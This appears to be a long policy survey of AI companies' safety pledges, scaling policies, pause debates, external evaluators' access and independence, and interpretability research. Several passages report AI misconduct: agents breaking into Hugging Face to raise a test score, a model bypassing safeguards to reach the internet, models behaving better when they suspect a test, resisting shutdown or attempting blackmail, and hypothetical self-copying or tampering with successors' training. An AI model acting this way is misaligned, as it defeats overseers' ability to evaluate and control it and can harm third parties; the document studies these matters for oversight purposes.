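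*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the company supports its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, protects privacy and protects children. A company scored a point for each yes supported by documents it had published by the end of 2024.

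The 16 companies' scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero may mean that a company broke its promise, or only that it published no evidence of keeping it. This ambiguity matters most for the security of model weights, since describing defences in detail may help a thief. Some of the 11 companies also build few models of their own, and Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI asked outside experts to attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House such tests.

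Wang and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the promises, which were often vaguely worded and did not require companies to report what they had done. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after signing, which would also help show what they would have done without signing.

### A promise to stop, and the argument about it

None of the White House promises required a company to stop anything. Anthropic went further in September 2023 with its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sorted models into safety levels by how much harm they could do. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached a level before the company had the safeguards for it.

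Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic who had helped draft the policy, defended it that October in a post called "RSPs are pauses done right". He welcomed the campaign for a pause but thought it lacked a coherent policy, because campaigners rarely said what would end the pause, whereas a good scaling policy sets conditions for both stopping and resuming. He also thought companies would accept a future pause more readily than an immediate one, and that governments could later make such policies compulsory.

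Simeon Campos, who founded the French group SaferAI, replied with "Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong". He argued that in other dangerous industries, a company first states how much risk is acceptable and then shows that its precautions keep the risk below that level. Anthropic had not stated such a level. Campos also disliked the name "responsible scaling" because it assumes that scaling can be responsible. He objected to a clause that let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards a catastrophe. He expected the policies to let companies promise a lot and deliver little, and to do harm unless someone changed them.

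In "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy", Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who ran the AI company Conjecture, criticized people who thought AI progress should stop but publicly praised scaling policies because they considered a stop infeasible. Leahy and Alfour called this lying because it predictably left others with false beliefs. They wrote that people had often told them they were a minority voice in AI safety. They also wrote that Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium sound extreme.

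Their complaint doesn't apply to someone who accepts a partial measure and says openly that it is not enough. Paul Christiano did this in his defence of scaling policies, published the same month, when he said that a lasting, global and enforced pause would reduce the risk further than even a very good policy.

### What the companies did with the promise

OpenAI published its own safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments they would publish safety frameworks by February 2025. They also agreed, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below their own thresholds.

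Companies began to loosen the frameworks soon after the Seoul deadline. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard for the next safety level, so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under that standard. Anthropic did apply the stricter safeguards, though, before it was sure the model required them.

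Some companies then seem to have broken their own rules. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several cases recorded by the Midas Project, a watchdog group:

- xAI said in August 2025 that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company replied that the limit did not apply to a model made for coding.
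- OpenAI classified a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as "high" risk for cyberattacks in February 2026, which should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard, but called the wording of the rule ambiguous.
- Google promised new risk tests whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think system that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for the model Google said it ran on. Google first relied on the older model's tests, then said that it had run additional ones.

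The xAI case is the clearest because the company had named a test and a number. OpenAI and Google could argue about what their own commitments meant, and no independent body existed to settle the question.

Later that month Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its policy, which no longer promised a pause whenever safeguards fell short. The company kept a much narrower commitment to delay development if it led the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. The change is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic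 had promised in Seoul.

### How the predictions of 2023 turned out

Hubinger was right that companies would agree to a future stop. Sixteen did so within eight months of his post. He was also partly right about regulation, since California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. But Anthropic dropped the promise without ever pausing under it. Companies may have found the promise easy to make because it required nothing of them at the time, which would also explain why it didn't last.

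Promising to stop later has another weakness. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (November 2026), by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, argues that a conditional pause can be harder to get from a company than an unconditional one, because the company must act on ambiguous evidence. Irving was writing about pauses that depend on what competitors do, but a scaling policy has the same difficulty. Staff have to decide from unclear tests whether their own model is dangerous, knowing that the answer may halt their work, and Karnofsky described nearly the same problem.

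Campos seems to have been right that the policies would promise more than companies delivered. He disliked an exception meant for extreme emergencies, but within three years Anthropic had dropped the general rule, citing ordinary competition. It is harder to say whether the policies did more harm than good, as he expected, because that depends on whether, without them, companies would have taken fewer precautions and governments would have done more.

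Leahy and Alfour feared that scaling policies would make a halt look like a fringe idea. Whether or not the policies had that effect, Amodei still called for slower progress in September 2026, though not for a halt, and the heads of rival companies quickly agreed with him.

Gallagher also quotes a later forecast, made by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht in July 2024, that has held up well. They wrote that companies would drop scaling policies once the policies became inconvenient, because the investors funding billion-dollar training runs would not accept commitments that cut into returns.

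The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, publishes an index of companies' safety practices. Reviewers for the July 2026 edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or removed earlier promises to pause near danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes the reviewers calling this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic still came first, with a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The reviewers failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral.

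Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, mostly using public documents. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, so another panel might have given higher grades. Mistral complained that the method penalised companies that release their models' weights for anyone to use. These objections apply much more to the grades than to the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing the old and new policies.

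### From an "option" to a six-week delay

In June 2026, four months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI. It added that if only one company stopped, the others would race ahead. The headline of The Straits Times' *Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026) turned this into a much stronger demand. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) treated Anthropic's suggestion as an old idea based on a mistaken fear of self-improving software. Two staff members of the campaign group ControlAI published a post called "Anthropic did not call for a pause", which was right about the wording.

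The next month, AI agents built on an internal OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

At the end of July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field. The signatories included Dario Amodei and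 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the list later grew to 1,386 names.

Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a count that put the letter's signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The employees were asking for the means to slow down later, and some wanted only a mild slowdown. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who said that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

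Amodei went further in September, days after Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI was helping to build its own successors much faster than before, and because the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if more capable agents had carried it out. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger. He wrote that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones.

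Amodei's plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Then companies and governments in democracies would agree on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman almost immediately promised evaluators the same access, in a reply that the blogger Manton Reece quotes in *Pacing the frontier* (2026).

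Anthropic did delay some training two months later. Amodei said in his November essay, in a paragraph that StanislavKrym reproduced, that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model bypassed its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

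The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's six weeks without pretraining will delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the total benefit could be greater than that of a two- or three-day delay, though outsiders would struggle to measure it.

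### Refusal, conditional acceptance and praise

ControlAI was among the groups that rejected Amodei's approach. In June, one of its staff, Alex Amadori, responded to an earlier essay in which Amodei had proposed testing AI models the way regulators test aircraft, with the power to block a release. Amadori wrote that "Development, not deployment, of powerful AI needs to be restricted at a global level". He also thought a coalition of democracies racing ahead would still have to cut corners on safety, and that whoever was losing might attack first.

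This objection is mostly that the measure wouldn't work, and Amadori said a worldwide restriction on development would. Amodei's November essay addressed a small part of the objection. He now wanted the government to be able to block dangerous training and use inside companies, as well as releases. But he still rejected a pause, and the power he proposed would apply in only one country.

Häggström, who scorned the 14-day wait, also refused on moral grounds. Other critics objected to the person making the offer. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the technology blogger Rod Trent wrote that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting the leading companies from competitors. The November delay doesn't fit this theory well, since it held back the company in the lead and imposed nothing on its rivals. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf thought it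 telling that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market listing.

Some people conditionally accepted what the companies have offered, though they want far more. Nate Soares of MIRI went through the July statement clause by clause. In the text that Mowshowitz reproduces, Soares called it "softpedaling" and objected to the opening words "To realize AI's potential", because AI also has the potential to wipe people out. He wanted the signatories to say that society might need to stop before automated research ran out of control. But he also wrote, "I'm glad this statement exists. It's progress."

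Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but thought that far fewer people would have signed it with the word "stop". He also accepted that "emerging risks" was deliberately ambiguous so that people with very different fears could sign. Leahy and Alfour had complained about this kind of wording in 2023, but this time many signatories added personal comments under the statement. Leo Gao of OpenAI used his to compare the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, so anyone who read on could see that the shared text did not express everything he believed.

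Lifland gave the clearest conditional response to the November essay. He supported mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and waiting periods, but still wanted a pause. Because the slowdown he thinks necessary is much longer than America's lead over China, he would try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume AI research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible.

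Irving also wanted companies to do more on their own. He proposed that one company pause frontier model training on terms that suited it, move its staff to safety work and products, and resume if no other company followed. He thought Alexander's criticism of unilateral stopping had missed this more moderate version. Anthropic's delay four weeks later looks a little like his proposal, but it covered only the pretraining of one model, and other research continued.

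Some people welcomed the delay. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post thought the statement alone was worth celebrating, because it was good for the head of the top AI company to state his concerns openly. Another, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. He argued that it was rational for the company to ask everyone to slow down while refusing to stop alone. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and a 60% chance when a less careful company does, stopping alone makes disaster more likely unless it persuades the others to stop too. A company that overrates its own carefulness will find this argument just as persuasive, so the argument needs support from somebody other than Anthropic.

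### Weakened promises and visible breaches

Companies backed away from the most demanding of these promises, and at least two of them cited competitors when they did. But outsiders could see the retreat because the promises were in writing. The Midas Project could compare xAI's limit of 50% with its score of 71.9%, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers could compare each company's new policy with its old one. Without written promises, the companies could have trained the same models, and their critics would have had much less evidence to cite.

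Companies have so far faced few consequences when caught breaking their commitments. xAI kept its coding model on the market. Its later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the same test, just inside the limit. The limit may have had some effect, or xAI may only have been aiming for that score. The frameworks also played little part in the stops that did happen in 2026. OpenAI paused after a break-in. Nine months after giving up its general promise to pause, Anthropic delayed its next model.

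Promises can also spread between companies. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He said those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Altman's quick promise on evaluators is consistent with this. Mowshowitz thinks the effect is usually good, but worries that some candidates may name a practice mainly to get the job. Anthropic's frameworks and the habit of weakening them also spread quickly between companies.

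It is much less clear whether the promises kept stronger laws away. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz found that broad industry participation in voluntary commitments did the most to reduce support for regulation, and nearly the whole AI industry joined the White House commitments. But nobody has measured that effect for AI, and legislators in California and New York used the companies' frameworks as a starting point for their laws. This may have made the laws easier to pass, but it also let the companies decide much of the laws' content. According to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, much less detailed document to comply with the California law and kept its fuller promises in the policy that no law enforces.

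Campaigners who accept voluntary commitments can ask for a named test and a number, which made xAI's breach easy to prove. They also need a rule about changing the commitment, such as six months' public notice or an outside body's consent. Anthropic announced its new policy openly, and its old policy allowed the change.

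## Evaluations of AI models

Many of the companies' safety promises depend on evaluations, because a company can't restrict a dangerous model until somebody discovers the danger. An evaluation is meant to reduce risk in three steps: testers find out what a model can do, they compare the result with a threshold, and a response follows if the model has crossed it.

Suppose making a dangerous virus involves 20 tasks, and a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that can guide a novice through at least 15 of them. Testers find that a new model can do this for 17. The test reduces the risk if the company responds by adding the safeguards or keeping the model to itself. If the company releases the model unchanged, the testers have learned something about the model, but the test hasn't reduced the risk.

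Testers can measure a model and compare it with a threshold, but it takes a law or a company's promise to require the company to act on the result. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, warns that placing outside evaluators inside AI companies "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Published results can also help indirectly, by alarming legislators or the public.

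Testers can show that a model is able to do something by getting it to do it, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that it can't, because they may have asked in the wrong way. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that evaluations can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities or reliably forecast what later models will do. It calls evaluations valuable and recommends improvements, but advises against relying on them as the main way to keep AI safe.

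### A campaigner's case against evaluations

A 2026 LessWrong post by an adviser to ControlAI makes the fullest case against evaluations. The adviser considers them harmful, wants no more money or attention to go to them, and thinks it plausible that the work should stop. In the adviser's view, people who fund or run evaluations should instead tell legislators and the public about the risk of extinction and the need to ban superintelligence.

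The post argues that evaluations make sense only if the law stops companies from developing or releasing dangerous models. The adviser says that no such law exists and that evaluations draw effort away from passing one. The adviser also argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof to the public, which has to show that a model is dangerous, when the company should have to show that it is safe. Evaluators call themselves independent, the adviser says, but they rely on AI companies for access and share staff and friends with them.

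The adviser adds that evaluators hardly ever mention extinction. A search for the word found no results on the UK AI Security Institute's website, two on METR's and one on Apollo Research's. In the adviser's experience, people take this silence as confirmation that the situation isn't urgent.

### Laws, and the work of passing them

Commenters replied that laws did exist. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models calls for outside evaluations, and California, New York, Texas and South Korea had all passed AI laws. But the adviser's concern about what happens after a bad result is reasonable. California's law, for example, requires a large developer to follow its own safety framework, so the company sets most of the conditions under which it would stop.

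Another commenter thought that laws and evaluations depended on each other, and that evaluations made a strong law more likely. Legislators will struggle to ban dangerous models if inspectors can't recognize them. They could create a powerful agency and let it work out the details, but that takes more political will and might produce a lot of procedure and little safety. If evaluators have already developed the tests, a law only has to require them. METR has given technical help to the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute.

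Evaluators have also given campaigners new evidence. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the assessment raised concern about how close companies were to recursive self-improvement, and some people in the field are calling for new rules against the practice. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the evaluator Apollo Research, has testified about misaligned AI in the US Senate.

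None of this shows that the money was well spent. One commenter thought the post overreached but still believed donors would have done better to fund Palisade Research, which is known for alarming demonstrations of what AI models do. The adviser says ControlAI now tends to cite Palisade's work on models that resist being shut down and Anthropic's on models that attempt blackmail. That work also consists of evaluations, so ControlAI evidently finds some tests useful. The adviser therefore objects mainly to organisations that test models in partnership with the companies.

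Whether those organisations take effort away from campaigning depends on what their staff and donors would otherwise do. A programmer who leaves METR may become a lobbyist or take a job at an AI company. Nobody seems to have studied this.

A commenter who partly agreed with the adviser warned of complacency. Suppose an evaluator tells a minister that a new model can't yet help anyone make a biological weapon. This may be true, but a minister who doesn't know how fast models improve could relax for years when the next model is six months away. Evaluators can reduce this danger by reporting the trend in capabilities along with the result.

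### Has a test ever held a model back?

The adviser wrote that, as far as they knew, no outside evaluation had ever forced a company to do anything. They also believed that no company had ever blocked, delayed or restricted a model before release because of one.

Companies have restricted models after their own tests, as Anthropic did when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic later gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos, apparently because the model is very good at finding flaws in software. American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings* reports that JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners and at first could not formally share its findings with smaller banks. Anthropic also paused the release of its next model in November 2026.

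Outside evaluators have had smaller effects, such as improving a product or a report without delaying a model. In 2025 testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed within one business day. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company's report didn't adequately support this conclusion, then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

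The Hugging Face break-in, which led OpenAI to pause training, began with a test, although evaluations are not meant to work this way.

The claim that tests have never constrained a model is therefore wrong if companies' own tests count. But the companies made the decision in all these cases, and there is no clear public example of an outside evaluator forcing a company to delay or withhold a model.

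One reason is that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may already have used the model internally for a long time. A misaligned model could copy itself within the company or tamper with the training of its successor. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

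### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof matters when a test doesn't clearly show whether a model is dangerous. The company can then release the model if the public has to prove danger, but must wait if the company has to prove safety. If the test clearly shows that the model is dangerous, the company should hold it back whoever has the burden.

Evaluations of the most capable models often give unclear results. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A rule that applies only when a model has definitely crossed the threshold would not take effect in this case, but a rule that applies unless the company can show that the model hasn't crossed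 it would.

In 2023 leading experts warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they still disagree about how likely this is, when it might happen and how to prevent it. The UK AI Security Institute says it does not aim to declare any system safe. Given this uncertainty, the adviser argues that a company should have to prove its research won't kill everyone before it continues.

One commenter sympathized but pointed out that the burden of proof was on the public before evaluators existed. In countries such as Britain and the United States, a company can generally do whatever the law doesn't forbid, so campaigners have to persuade legislators to restrict it. The commenter compared AI with medicines, which American companies could once sell without proving them safe or effective. Congress required evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, and evidence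 of effectiveness in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. The commenter believed that earlier rules had helped make the 1962 law possible.

The commenter is right that evaluators didn't shift the burden of proof. But Congress shifted it for medicines only after disasters, and the adviser is trying to prevent a disaster that might leave nobody to pass the law. The adviser's aim is also compatible with testing. Anthropic took on the burden, at least briefly, in its handling of Claude Opus 4, and legislators could write the same approach into law.

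### Safety cases and the "stamp of approval"

A *safety case* is an argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some people in the AI industry want to use safety cases to control the pace of AI progress. Before deploying a model, a company would have to convince outside auditors that the model would not cause harm or escape human control. If the company failed, it would have to halt development until it had dealt with the auditors' concerns. This ought to satisfy much of the adviser's complaint, because it would put the burden of proof on the company and attach a consequence to failure.

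In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, published on the AI Futures Project's blog on 30 November 2026, Westover (2026) points out that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to judge long, controversial arguments without an agreed standard, while companies and governments pressed them to let work continue. Westover expects that many dangerous models would pass, and that companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

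This is a prediction that safety cases would provide cover for the status quo. Tobacco companies at least knew that their tar readings were misleading, but even AI companies and their auditors might not know that a safety case's reassurance was false.

Westover also thinks that perfect auditors would not be enough. Even if they had a magic box that could tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm, a company could obey it and still build a model too dangerous to deploy, which spies could then steal. Waiting for the box to indicate danger would be like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than the driver thinks. Companies would also have a reason to keep their best models private, so the public would know less about what AI could do.

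Westover also lists the opposite danger, that an unclear standard might stop American companies for too long and let an adversary build powerful AI first. This is in tension with the fear that safety cases would not stop anybody, but auditors without a clear standard could easily be too lenient with one company and too strict with another.

Instead, Westover proposes measures that don't require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe:

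- Companies could not use a model for AI research during the first six months after making it.
- They could not use any model made after January 2026 for AI research.
- They could spend little or no computing power on AI research, for instance at most 10% of what they were spending at the end of 2026.

These measures are meant as stopgaps while companies improve their security, researchers develop a science of risk assessment, and governments try to agree on an international ban. The six-month rule is the same kind of measure as Anthropic's 14-day wait, but about 13 times as long. Westover's refusal is strategic, because it comes with acceptable partial measures and an explanation of why they avoid the problem. It is also limited, because Westover wants governments to use risk assessments as one of several guides to how fast AI should progress.

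The argument is persuasive against relying on safety cases alone, but less so against using them at all. If auditors wrongly approve four out of five dangerous models, they still stop the fifth. Refusing the audits makes sense only if the approvals do more harm than stopping that fifth model prevents, for example by persuading Congress to drop a six-month rule it would otherwise have passed.

### Are the evaluators independent?

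The adviser's third complaint is that AI companies have power over evaluators and are friendly with them. The companies decide which models evaluators see, when they see them and what evaluators have to keep secret. Unnamed insiders told the adviser that they couldn't criticize a company publicly without losing access. METR's chief executive used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, and senior staff at the UK AI Security Institute have also come from AI companies.

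Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it gives them. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies and that METR works from a research centre where some of those people also work. An accountant with ties like these would probably have to hand the audit to somebody else.

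Commenters on the adviser's post replied that the field is small and that bank regulators often come from banks. One commenter thought critics should judge evaluators by what they do instead of whom they know. Another commenter thought it would still be very good to have an evaluator with no links to the companies' social circle.

METR does fairly well if judged by its conduct. It publicly criticized Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave it more access, the opposite of what the adviser's insiders would have predicted. According to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. It has also evaluated models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. But METR is only one evaluator, and a smaller group with less of a reputation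 might be more afraid of losing access.

The October arrangement put six METR employees in Anthropic's offices, with company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). The company can't veto their conclusions but can require them to omit some information, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some details are commercially sensitive or could help malicious people.

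According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with four companies, where they removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from exceptions that the report identifies. Evaluators with closer access may see better evidence but be able to publish less of it for others to check.

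OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Sam Altman had promised employee-like access in September, and on 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The published terms differ from one evaluator to another:

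| Arrangement | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people in the company's offices | Non-public information | Whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions limit its conclusions |
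| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. NPR reported that before employees can have substantive conversations with Apollo's team, they need OpenAI's approval or the team must involve the company. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

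Under the most troubling of these terms, Transluce will not report publicly on internal models. If the worst risks may arise before release, as Apollo Research argues, these are the models the public most needs to hear about. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which sits above the company's managers but is still part of OpenAI's own governance.

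Amodei compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Bank supervisors have legal authority, while METR can only publish what it finds. The adviser and Gyges are therefore right that evaluators have little power over the companies, but they have a much weaker case that evaluators are too compromised to speak honestly.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, conditionally accepted OpenAI's programme. He was glad that the company had voluntarily chosen credible evaluators, but said the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce's pilot should end in mid-January 2027, and both sides intend to follow it with a fuller assessment and broader access. If OpenAI doesn't widen access then, people who suspected that the programme was mainly for show will have a stronger argument.

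## Interpretability and alignment work inside AI companies

Evaluators mostly judge a model by how it behaves, so a model that recognizes a test can mislead them by behaving well until the test is over. Interpretability researchers try to find out what happens inside the model. Many work for AI companies, alongside colleagues who work on *alignment*, which means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend. Some critics doubt this research will ever be reliable, and others think it protects the companies even when it succeeds.

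### How researchers look inside a model

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them step by step until it produces an answer. A *probe* is the simplest way to read them. Researchers might record the activations while a model reads 1,000 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, then train a small program, the probe, to tell the two groups apart using only the activations. If the probe also works on new requests, the activations contain information about harm, though the model may not be using it.

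A *sparse autoencoder* finds patterns in a model's activations without a preset list. It represents each set of activations as a mixture of a few *features* from a very large dictionary. Researchers guess what a feature means from the texts that trigger it, then strengthen or suppress it to see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in 2024, Claude started claiming to be the bridge.

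Methods like these can show when a model's account of its own reasoning is false. In March 2025 Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as children learn at school. But Anthropic said its tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it had tried.

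### Doubts about whether it works

In August 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who now runs the French group CeSIA, published "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability". He reviewed a list of ways the research was supposed to reduce risk and rejected nearly all of them. He thought researchers could detect deception more easily by studying behaviour, and that a dangerous plan might emerge only as a model interacted with the world, so inspecting the model beforehand would not reveal it. He also thought interpretability attracted too many of the people entering AI safety.

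In May 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott objected more generally that large models resemble brains or the weather, which nobody can explain by listing all the parts and what each one does. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and they doubted that anyone could compress so much into an explanation a person could follow. They cited a DeepMind study of how a large model picks the right letter in a multiple-choice question. The researchers put a great deal of work into an explanation, but it held only partly when they changed the letters. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommended studying broad patterns across a whole model instead.

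Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the list that Segerie attacked. In March 2025 his team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes at detecting harmful requests, and made them a lower priority. Two months later he wrote that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI, though he still wanted it as one safeguard among several. In December his team stopped trying to explain completely how models work and chose narrower safety problems on which it could measure progress.

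Dario Amodei was more hopeful in "The Urgency of Interpretability" (April 2025), where he set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. He feared that very powerful AI might arrive first, and argued that limits on chip exports to China could give researchers more time.

The methods have since become useful for particular questions. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic suppressed features linked to suspecting a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so ordinary evaluations had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. In April 2026 the company reported signs that Claude Mythos sometimes suspected a test without writing so. Such checks may matter more as other kinds of monitoring get harder, a concern *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) raises about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

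Interpretability also did fairly well in an experiment in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model to have a hidden aim. Three of four teams discovered the aim, and the one that failed had no access to the model's internals. But the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability alone contributed.

None of these methods can establish that a model is safe. Samuel Marks, who led that experiment, now heads a team at Anthropic that studies how to oversee models. In September 2026 he said researchers had no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Segerie was probably too pessimistic about whether the methods would become useful, but he and Nanda were right to doubt that they would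 provide strong guarantees by now.

### Whether interpretability is cover

Unreliable research provides cover for the status quo only if it reassures legislators or the public enough that they ask less of AI companies. Segerie warned of a false sense of control. A minister who sees a colourful map of a model's "thoughts" may conclude that its developers understand it, even though they have explained only a small part of what it does.

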